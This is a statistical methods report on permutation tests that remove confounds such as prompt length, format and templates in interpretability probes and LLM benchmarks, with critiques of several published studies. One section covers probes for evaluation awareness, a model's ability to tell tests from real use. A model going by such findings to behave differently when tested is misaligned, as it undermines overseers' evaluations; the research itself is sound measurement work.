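For yes/no refusal scores, the researcher first estimates the probability of refusal from the confounds, for example with a logistic regression on length. Call it pᵢ for prompt i. Suppose the model refused prompt i and answered prompt j. If the activations don't matter, the odds in favour of the swapped arrangement over the current one are

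pⱼ(1 − pᵢ) / [pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)]

Suppose two prompts have refusal probabilities of 50% and 20%. If the model refused only the first, the odds of a swap are 0.25, so the test swaps the scores with probability 0.2. If the model refused only the second, the odds are 4 and the probability is 0.8. When the two refusal probabilities are equal, the test swaps the scores half the time.

To produce a shuffle, the researcher pairs up the prompts at random, swaps each pair with the probability just described, and repeats this for many rounds. The researcher first runs this procedure once from the real data to reach a common starting point, then runs it separately from that point for each shuffle. Starting every shuffle from the real data instead would treat the real data differently from the shuffles.

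Berrett and colleagues' test uses a model of the variable being tested given the confounds. Here, that would mean modelling 8,192 activation dimensions jointly, but conditional independence is symmetrical, so the researcher can model the refusal scores given the confounds instead. The test is exact at any sample size if the model is right. Otherwise, the false positive rate exceeds its nominal level by at most the total variation distance between the true and assumed distributions of all the scores, which is the largest difference in any event's probability under the two distributions. This bound requires the researcher to fit the model on separate prompts.

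Some such assumption is unavoidable. If length is continuous, no two prompts have exactly the same length, so any pattern in the data could come from an extremely jagged length effect, in which every length has its own typical activation and its own refusal rate. No finite sample can rule this out. This is the intuition behind Shah and Peters's proof that no test can be both valid and powerful without assumptions. A stratified shuffle assumes that the effect of length barely changes within a bin, and the conditional permutation test assumes a good estimate of the refusal probabilities. A researcher can at least partly check both assumptions.

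### Crossing the confound with the label

Restricting the shuffle cannot help if the confound and the label always occur together. This is a common problem in research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers typically train a probe to separate benchmark questions from user prompts. The benchmark questions tend to be multiple-choice or otherwise structured, while the user prompts are conversational.

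Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by adding the missing combinations. A language model rewrote user prompts as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a dialogue test stood in for conversational test prompts. The table shows how often probes on Llama-3.1-8B labelled each group "evaluation":

| Training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational tests | User prompts | Rewritten user prompts |
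|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user prompts only | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The usual probe is almost perfect on the two groups it trained on, but its accuracy across all four groups, weighted equally, is 51%, about the same as guessing. Training on all four raises this to 98%. When user prompts were rewritten in a formal academic tone without the benchmark structure, the usual probe labeled almost none of them "evaluation", so it was responding to the layout rather than the tone.

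The benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the original user prompts 113, so Devbunova sampled user prompts to match the benchmark questions in 30 length bins. The first probe was trained on these matched groups and still learned format. The prompts in a different evaluation-awareness dataset also differed in more than length. Noël (2026) reanalyzed that dataset in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* and found that a classifier using only word counts could separate the dataset's test prompts from its user prompts with an AUC of 0.993, while length alone reached 0.595.

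Devbunova did not try regressing format out, but in the usual training data format and label are the same column, so doing this would leave every label at zero. Shuffling within formats would change no labels, so p would be 1. If format and label had a correlation of 0.9, regression would leave 19% of the variation in the label, and 100 prompts would be about as informative as 19. A balanced crossed design keeps all of the label's variation and prevents format from helping the probe predict the label, whatever the shape of format's effect.

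The 98% is still not clean evidence of evaluation awareness. Each kind of test prompt came from its own datasets, while both groups of user prompts came from the same chat logs, so a probe trained on all four groups could partly be detecting the source. The conversational tests, which Devbunova describes as a proxy, were also shorter than the other groups because the length matching covered only the original comparison. Holding out an entire source during training would be a harder test.

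### Tokens and templates

Confounds make some swaps implausible even if the prompts are independent. Dependence between prompts causes a separate problem, because shuffling observations one at a time breaks up groups of dependent observations.

Tokens are the most obvious case. In *From Prerequisites to Predictions*, Korun (2026) gave GPT-2 three kinds of prompt, each designed to cause a different type of hallucination. There were 15 prompts of each kind, and the model generated 60 tokens for each prompt, or about 900 tokens per kind. Korun compared the kinds on several measures of the model's internal states, first treating each token as an observation and then each prompt's average, and repeated the experiment 20 times with new random seeds. Depending on the comparison, the token-level tests reached significance 4 to 16 times as often as the tests on prompt averages. The largest difference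 was 80% of runs compared with 5%.

A small correlation between tokens is enough to cause this. If any two of the m tokens from a prompt have correlation ρ, the variance of a group's average is larger than for independent tokens by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 60 tokens and ρ = 0.05, the factor is about 4, and a nominal 5% test rejects about 32% of the time. Even ρ = 0.01 raises the rate to about 12%.

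Korun's repeated runs have a similar limitation. One kind of prompt had the lowest average activation norm in 19 of 20 runs, although the difference was significant in at most 4. The agreement between runs shows that the result doesn't depend on the random seed, but all 20 runs used the same 45 prompts, so the result might not hold for new prompts of the same kind.

A block permutation keeps dependent observations together. The right version depends on where the label varies:

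- If every observation in a block has the same label, the researcher swaps the labels of whole blocks. For Korun's data, that means giving all 60 tokens of a prompt the same new label.
- If the label varies within blocks, the researcher shuffles only inside them. With 20 templates and five paraphrases of each, where the model refuses some paraphrases and answers others, this also controls for anything the paraphrases share, such as topic.

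Swapping whole blocks can leave very few arrangements. If 100 prompts come from six templates, three for each label, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, and the smallest one-sided p-value is 1/20. Blocks of different sizes can't be swapped directly, so it is often easier to average each block into one row, as Korun did. Averages over more tokens are less noisy, so the studentised statistic is needed if block size is related to what the researcher is testing.

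The held-out data need the same care. Zhang and colleagues had trained their probe on plain-text versions of the prompts it later scored in encoded form. When they trained on half the prompts and scored the other half, the highest AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.845. The smaller training set doesn't fully explain the drop, because on several encodings the retrained probes still scored 0.15 to 0.24 higher on prompts they had seen. Shuffling the evaluation labels can't reveal this advantage, since it also separates the previously seen prompts from their labels. A similar problem affected the study by He and colleagues, where in 37% of cases a test token from the category had a variant of the same word in the training set, such as "Dog" for "dog". They repeated the analysis with all variants of a word on the same side of the split.

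Templates can matter much more than the number of prompts. Noël put identical tasks into 36 template pairs, each matching one of six templates that present a task as an evaluation with one of six that present it as ordinary use. For each pair, the difference between the average activations under the two templates gave an "evaluation" direction. Two directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37.

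Noël then estimated how reliably such a direction ranks models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one wrapper, the reliability was 0.018. An unlimited number of tasks would raise it only to 0.021, while an unlimited number of wrappers would raise it to 0.541. These figures come from four models and differed considerably in two other model families, but adding wrappers helped more than adding tasks in all three families. A shuffle over hundreds of tasks in one wrapper can therefore give a tiny p-value for a difference that disappears in the next wrapper, so a test of a claim about evaluation prompts in general should treat each wrapper as a block.

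The smallest block within which labels can be swapped is a pair. One published direction in Noël's reanalysis was an average difference over 204 questions, each appearing twice with different answer letters. Noël randomly flipped the sign of each pair's difference, which swaps the labels within a pair but keeps the two versions of a question together. The resulting meaningless directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Shuffling all the labels would have mixed differences between questions into the null distribution, and so would have tested a different estimate.

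### Rotation and blocks

Row rotation is hard to combine with blocks. In the earlier four-prompt example, suppose the two shorter prompts come from one template and the two longer ones from another. Both Huh–Jhun rows put half their squared weight on each template, so neither row belongs to a single block, and a researcher can no longer shuffle within templates or swap whole templates.

With Theil's method, each row in the same example has about 95% of its squared weight on one template, so the researcher can label the row with that template. The restriction is then approximate, because every row still contains a little of the other template. The researcher also has to choose which prompts to drop so that enough remain in each block. Freedman–Lane with restricted shuffles is simpler when there are many small blocks, because each residual still belongs to one prompt.

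### Layers and checkpoints

Neighbouring layers of a model have similar activations. This does not inflate false positives when the researcher applies the same shuffle of prompts to every layer, as Zhang and colleagues did before taking the best AUC. The shuffled data keep the dependence between layers, so the cutoff for the best layer accounts for it.

Dependence between neighbouring layers does matter when the layers themselves are the observations. For example, a researcher might correlate probe accuracy at each layer with the effect of intervening at that layer. Shuffling the layers would remove the smoothness of both profiles. Noël measured a correlation of 0.89 between evaluation directions at neighbouring layers. If two unrelated profiles were that smooth, their correlation would have roughly nine times the variance it has under shuffling, at least for a long series.

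A circular shift keeps neighbouring values together by moving the whole profile along by a random number of positions, with values that fall off the end re-entering at the start. He and colleagues used this to test whether six measures of change in a model's output weights peaked at the same point in training. The p-values were 0.005, 0.005 and 0.04 in three models from one family, and 0.12 in a model from another.

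Shifting six series independently gives many combinations, but a single profile of 32 layers has only 31 shifts besides the original, so its p-value can't fall below 1/32. The method also assumes that the profile behaves much the same way throughout. That is doubtful for profiles over training, where most change happens early, and for profiles across layers, where the first and last often differ from the rest.

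### Pairwise similarities

Some studies compare similarities between items instead of the items themselves. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, asked eight language models to choose the words most closely related to a given word. They then compared the similarities implied by these choices with the similarities between the models' activations for the same 5,000 words. The average correlation, estimated from 500,000 word pairs, was 0.43.

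The 5,000 words form about 12.5 million pairs. If those pairs were independent, a correlation of only 0.003 would be significant, but they aren't, because each word appears in 4,999 of them. When Schiekiera and colleagues predicted the activation similarities, they allowed for this by splitting the words, rather than the pairs, into training and test sets and using only pairs with both words in the same set.

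A significance test can produce many false positives if it ignores the fact that pairs share prompts. Suppose 100 prompts give 4,950 pairs, and half the variance in each set of similarities arises because some prompts are more similar to the rest overall than others are. By an approximate calculation, a test that shuffles pairs freely would reject the null hypothesis about 60% of the time when the two sets are unrelated.

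The Mantel test, which ecologists and geneticists use for distances, avoids this by shuffling the items. The researcher relabels the prompts in one matrix, moving each row together with its column, and leaves the other matrix alone:

S*(i, j) = S(π(i), π(j))

Here π is a random reordering of the prompts. The reordering keeps all the similarities that involve a given prompt together, so the test is exact if the prompts are exchangeable. The equal-length shuffle of Gjølbye and colleagues is a restricted version of this procedure.

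Confounds violate exchangeability here too. If long prompts resemble other long prompts in both activations and behaviour, the two matrices will be correlated even when activations and behaviour are unrelated given length. The partial Mantel test is meant to correct for this with a third matrix of the length differences between prompts. It regresses both similarity matrices on the third and correlates the residuals.

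This can fail in two ways. Shuffling the residual matrix without refitting repeats the error in Kennedy's shortcut. Refitting after each shuffle addresses that error, but the prompts are still not exchangeable. Suppose an activation and a behaviour score follow unrelated smooth curves in prompt length. Prompts of similar length then have similar values, so the chance correlation between the curves varies as if there were only a handful of prompts, roughly one for each bend. Relabelling treats all 100 prompts as independent, and subtracting a trend in length difference leaves most of each curve in place.

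Guillot and Rousset (2013) demonstrated this in *Dismantling the Mantel Tests* with simulated spatial data, in which nearby locations have similar values. When both variables had this structure, the partial Mantel test's error was nearly as large as the simple test's. They advise against both tests in that situation.

A researcher can avoid the third matrix by swapping labels only between prompts of the same format and similar length, which keeps both curves in the shuffled data. If the effects are close to linear, the researcher can instead remove the confounds from the prompts before computing any similarities, then rotate the rows and compare the tables with CKA.

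## Checking a test before trusting it, and judging published results

Most of the false positive rates given so far in this report come from approximate formulas or artificial data. Real activations have outliers and a particular effective dimension, and real prompts often come in groups. Researchers can measure a test's false positive rate on their own prompts by running it many times on made-up behaviour scores for which the null hypothesis is true.

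### A calibration procedure

The researcher keeps the real activations and confounds and replaces only the scores:

1. Regress the real scores on the confounds. Keep the fitted values, and estimate the noise variance as the residual sum of squares divided by N − R.
2. Give each prompt a fake score, equal to its fitted value plus a fresh random number with that variance. For yes/no scores, estimate each prompt's refusal probability with a logistic regression and draw a fake label from it.
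3. Run the whole pipeline on the fake scores, including any choice of layer, any tuning and the permutation test.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 2,000 times, and count how often p ≤ 0.05.

The fake scores are related to the activations only through the confounds, so every rejection is a false positive. If the true rejection rate is 5%, the rate measured over 2,000 runs has a standard error of √(0.05 × 0.95/2,000), or 0.49 percentage points, so a valid test will usually reject between 81 and 119 times. Residualise-then-shuffle should reject about 140 times with one activation dimension, 100 prompts and 16 confound columns.

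Each run needs only 99 shuffles, because an exact test then rejects exactly 5% of the time. For a scan over 8,192 dimensions, the researcher counts the runs in which any dimension is significant after correction. If the test fails, the researcher can try other tests on the same fake scores, but should choose one before computing a p-value for the real scores.

Normal noise and straight-line confound effects are the easiest case, so the researcher should repeat the procedure with less convenient fake scores:

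- **Heavy-tailed noise.** Draw the noise from a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom and divide by √3, which gives it a variance of 1 before scaling.
- **Unequal variance.** Make the noise larger in some prompt formats than in others, as in the earlier refusal example.
- **Curved length effects.** Add a squared or logarithmic length term to the fake scores, but leave it out of the confound table.
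- **Grouped prompts.** Give all prompts from the same template a shared random number as part of their noise. The residuals of the real scores show roughly how large it should be.

The last two can matter a lot. Suppose that, after the linear fit, the same nonlinear function of length explains 10% of the variance in both the fake scores and one activation dimension. By a rough calculation, the Freedman–Lane test then rejects about 14% of the time with 100 prompts and 89% with 1,000. No unrestricted shuffle fixes this, because the confound table omits the nonlinear term.

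Suppose the prompts are grouped into 20 templates of five prompts each, and the template accounts for 30% of the noise in the scores and half the variance of the activation dimension. Freedman–Lane with unrestricted shuffles then gives a false positive about 12% of the time. Shuffling within templates should bring the rate back to about 5%.

To measure power, the researcher adds a known signal to the fake scores, such as a multiple of one residualised activation dimension. In the running example, a valid test should detect a partial correlation of 0.3 about 80% of the time. Kernel statistics and ridge probes detect a signal much more easily along a high-variance direction than along a low-variance one, so it's worth testing each direction separately. Comparing the power of two tests is fair only if both have false positive rates close to 5%.

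The procedure can't reveal a missing confound, or a mediator or collider among the 16 columns, because the researcher generates the fake scores from those same columns.

### Comparing with randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a different null hypothesis. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard methods found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The paper argues that interpretability methods can fail similarly, finding plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

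Its remedy is to keep the prompts and labels, replace the trained network with B randomly initialised copies, and train the same probe on each copy. The p-value formula is the same as in a permutation test, except that the count is the number of random networks whose probe does at least as well as the trained network's.

One experiment trained probes on each layer of BERT, an older language model, to classify 1,000 film-review sentences as positive or negative. Every layer's probe beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random networks. A random network still gives different words different vectors, and the words in a review reveal much of its sentiment. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random networks.

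A permutation test and a randomised-network test can therefore disagree in either direction. A label shuffle would almost certainly find the sentiment probes significant, because the activations do contain information about sentiment. The comparison with random networks shows only that training hadn't made that information detectably easier to read. Conversely, training might make prompt length easier to read from the activations. If length predicts refusal, a probe that detects only length could then beat every random network but fail a permutation test that accounts for length.

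The result also depends on which weights the researcher randomises. In another experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small language model. This time the random networks kept the trained word embeddings, which alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better. Scoring higher than these networks is evidence that the later layers add something to the embeddings, which is a narrower claim than saying the model represents location.

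To study refusal, the researcher can keep the trained model's refusal scores and replace only its activations with those from the random networks, after removing the same confounds. All the networks process the same prompts, so the resulting p-value doesn't account for the choice of prompts. The researcher needs both tests to claim that training produced a representation related to refusal beyond what length explains.

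### Three studies that removed confounds

To judge a published p-value, a reader needs N, R and a description of what the researchers refitted after each shuffle. Three studies from 2026 illustrate the checks.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, studied steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They measured how well the activations for desired and undesired answers separate, and correlated this with how strongly the model responds to steering. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested whether a model's confidence in the first token of its answer reveals errors, and whether this confidence merely tracks answer length. Kevin Guan (2026), in *Latent States in Neural Networks*, trained classifiers on successive periods of Reddit posts and Yelp reviews and grouped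 the periods into states based on the classifiers' weights. (This is not the Guan who published a permutation test in 2024.)

The last column gives the false positive rate that the formula for one activation dimension predicts if a researcher shuffles residuals from both sides without refitting:

| Study | N | R | Predicted rate at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattarai and Alhanai, Llama-3.1-8B | 1,216 if they used all 32 layers | 32 or 38 | 5.3% or 5.4% |
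| Gabriel and Wang | 1,000 | 2 | 5.0% |
| Guan, Reddit | 1,190 | 3 | 5.0% |
| Guan, Yelp | 3,080 | 3 | 5.0% |

The inflation would be negligible in all three studies, even if they had used the shortcut. Dependence between observations matters much more in two of them.

**Steerability.** Bhattarai and Alhanai treated each combination of dataset and layer as one observation, with 38 datasets per model. They regressed both variables on indicators for layer, or on indicators for dataset, and correlated the residuals. They don't state the number of observations, but one of their bootstrap intervals for a correlation near zero is about ±0.06, which is consistent with roughly 1,000 independent observations. They call the pooled partial correlations significant but don't name a test.

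However, layers of the same model are not independent. A dataset that is easy to steer at one layer will often be easy to steer at the next, so the effective sample size after controlling for layer could be close to 38. With 38 independent observations, a partial correlation needs to be about 0.32 to be significant. The main result would still be significant, because the best separation measure, a signal-to-noise ratio, had a partial correlation of at least 0.64 in every model. The weakest result, a pooled partial correlation of 0.07 for intrinsic dimension (an estimate of how many directions the activations vary in), would not.

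They also controlled for layer and dataset separately, but never for both at once. If separation and steerability both peak in the middle layers of every dataset, controlling for dataset alone leaves that shared pattern in place. A stricter analysis would remove the effects of both layer and dataset, shuffle each dataset's layer-by-layer profile as a block, and refit both sets of indicators after each shuffle.

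Gabriel and Wang removed one yes/no variable, whether the answer was correct, from both first-token confidence and answer length. On one set of questions, the correlations between confidence and length were between −0.13 and −0.16 before the removal and between −0.02 and −0.04 after it. With 1,000 questions, correlations smaller than about 0.06 in either direction are within chance variation. On a second set, two of the three models still had correlations of −0.18 and −0.17, well beyond that threshold. Gabriel and Wang report no p-values for these correlations and list the remaining sensitivity to length as a limitation.

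Nothing in the design suggests strong dependence between questions. But all three models answered the same 1,000 questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across three separate samples. The partial correlations also don't show whether confidence would still predict errors among answers of equal length.

*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) checked this for other measures of uncertainty by dividing answers into five length groups. On one benchmark, the share of Llama-2-13B's answers containing unsupported statements rose from 27% in the shortest group to 85% in the longest. Length predicted such statements well overall, but barely better than chance within groups. The probability a model assigned to its whole answer still predicted them within every group for Mistral-7B, but its predictive power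 fell to near or below chance for both Llama models.

**Drifting data.** Guan tested each classifier on every other time period, which gave 1,190 ordered pairs from 35 periods of Reddit posts and 3,080 from 56 periods of Yelp reviews. The question was whether classifiers do better on periods in the same state, after accounting for time lag and for differences in the mix of labels. Guan ran two tests:

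- A Freedman–Lane test shuffled the residuals among pairs with the same time lag and refitted the full model. It gave p < 0.0001 for Reddit and p = 0.0234 for Yelp.
- A second test regressed the confounds out of the performance scores once, then shuffled the same-state labels among pairs with the same lag. It gave p < 0.0001 for Reddit and p = 0.0001 for Yelp.

Removing confounds from only one side usually makes a test conservative, so Kennedy's error doesn't explain the smaller Yelp p-value in the second test. The tests also use different statistics, so the gap between their p-values doesn't show which test is right.

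The Yelp coefficient in the Freedman–Lane test was −0.0003, but it was significantly higher than the shuffled values, which were centred further below zero. Guan attributes the shuffled values' negative centre to the overlap between states and confounds. Overlap alone can't cause it, because the coefficient would average exactly zero over unrestricted shuffles. Shuffling within lags preserves the average residual at each lag, so a curved lag effect that the linear term misses will shift every shuffled coefficient. It is therefore appropriate to compare the Yelp coefficient with the shifted values.

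Dependence between pairs is a more serious problem for both tests. Each Reddit period appears in 68 of the 1,190 pairs, 34 of them as the training period, so one unusually good classifier affects 34 results. Guan subtracted the average score for each test period, but not for each training period. Shuffling pairs separately can then make the p-values too small, as with the pairwise similarities discussed earlier. This matters most for Yelp, where the effect is weak.

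A further test compared the states with a division of the timeline into equal blocks. On Reddit, the same-state advantage was 0.1092 for the states and 0.1041 for the equal blocks, with p < 0.0001 for the difference. But the shuffles scattered neighbouring periods by assigning periods to states at random. Almost any division into consecutive blocks would have a larger same-state advantage than these scattered groups, so the p-value is weak evidence that the states are better than equal blocks. Rearranging the lengths of the states while keeping each one consecutive would be a fairer comparison, and would also keep all the pairs for a given period together.

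### Scores adjusted for response length

Benchmarks graded by a language model tend to favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early correction for AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's answers. Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then predicted the win rate with the length difference set to zero.

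One GPT-4 model's win rate had varied from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether it was asked for concise or detailed answers. The correction narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, but some sensitivity to length remained. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) later raised another model's corrected win rate from 23% to 29% by changing the requested length.

The inflation formula isn't relevant here, because Dubois and colleagues didn't shuffle residuals and each model's fit has only three coefficients for 805 comparisons. They treat length as a mediator instead of a confound, so the corrected score estimates how the model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The correction raised the rank correlation with a leaderboard of human preferences from 0.94 to 0.98. That improvement had a bootstrap p-value of 0.07, based on 38 models. The AlpacaEval leaderboard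 includes several versions of GPT-4, and if the 38 models do too, they are not fully independent.

More recent benchmarks often subtract a fixed penalty per character. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes the adjustment for HealthBench, a set of benchmarks for medical answers:

adjusted score = score − c × (length − 2,000)

On HealthBench Hard, c is 0.0000784. The adjusted scores were 25.3 out of 100 for KMed-31B, whose answers averaged about 4,100 characters, and 41.2 for GPT-5.6-sol, whose answers averaged about 1,700. Without the adjustment, the scores would be roughly 42 and 39, so the penalty reverses the order of the two models. Any value of c above about 15% of the one used would also reverse it.

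Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, estimated their own length penalty. They asked two models for concise, default and detailed answers to 406 questions, and found that scores rose by 0.058, on a scale from 0 to 1, for every extra 1,000 characters. They then applied this slope to ten models on 1,217 questions. The ranking didn't change on questions based on real laboratory reports, but on standardised cases Kimi-K3 replaced Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro in second place.

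Zhao and colleagues call this a sensitivity analysis and didn't formally test the differences between models, so there is no p-value to inflate. The uncertainty is in the slope, which comes from only two models. Asking for a longer answer also changes the answer's content. If someone later tested the adjusted scores by shuffling while holding the slope fixed, the test would leave out the uncertainty in the slope, as in Braun's contamination study.

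*InclusionMed* (2026) applies the HealthBench adjustment to 4,200 grades per model before averaging them. If several grades are for the same task, a significance test should treat them as one block.

False-positive inflation can be large when the regression includes an indicator for every item. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) regressed a judge's scores on log response length, with indicators for each model and scenario, and found that longer responses scored lower. Ordinary regression standard errors account for the number of indicators, but residualise-then-shuffle would not. If every model responds once to every scenario, each added scenario also adds a confound column, so adding scenarios never eliminates the inflation. With many scenarios, a nominal 5% test rejects a true null about 17% of the time for two models, 8% for five and 6% for ten.

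### Choosing a test

More than one row can apply. For example, a probe trained on templated prompts needs both whole-pipeline shuffles and blocks.

| Situation | Test | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| One activation dimension and one score | Freedman–Lane with a t-statistic | Studentise if the error variance may be unequal |
| Thousands of dimensions tested one at a time | Freedman–Lane, recording the largest absolute t-statistic in each shuffle | Use the same shuffle for every dimension |
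| Many dimensions combined and scored on the same prompts | Ridge, kernel or a few principal components, with refitting or row rotation | Least squares has no power once P ≥ N − R |
| Two tables with several columns each | Row rotation | Unreliable with extremely heavy tails in both tables |
| Linear probe with yes/no labels, scored on held-out prompts | Shuffle labels within length bins, or shuffle residualised activations and repeat the fold-wise correction | Rerun all tuning that uses the labels |
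| Confound with a few values, such as format | Shuffle within each value | Each value needs prompts with different scores |
| Length effect of unknown shape | Shuffle within length bins | Larger samples need more bins |
| Tokens, templates or repeated grades | Swap whole blocks, shuffle within them, or average each block first | A few blocks can't give a small p-value |
| Similarities between pairs of prompts | Relabel prompts, only among those with similar confounds | Never shuffle pairs separately |
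| Few prompts and clearly non-normal errors | Wen and colleagues' residual permutation test | Low power; errors must be exchangeable |
| More confounds than prompts | Ridge version of Freedman–Lane | Some confounding remains |
| Format and label always coincide | None | Collect the missing combinations |

### What to report

A paper that removes confounds before a permutation test should report:

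- what counts as one observation, how many there are, and how many separate prompts, templates or datasets they come from;
- every confound column, with R counting the intercept and each indicator, and the reason for treating each variable as a confound;
- whether the researchers removed the confounds from the activations, the scores or both, and whether they fitted the correction on all the prompts or only the training folds;
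- what they shuffled, any restrictions on the shuffles, and which steps they repeated each time;
- the test statistic, the number of dimensions it combines and, for kernel or ridge statistics, the effective dimension;
- the number of shuffles, the p-value formula and, for row rotation, how they chose Q;
- the size of the association before and after removing the confounds;
- the false positive rate from the calibration procedure, the number of runs, and the power to detect a stated signal.
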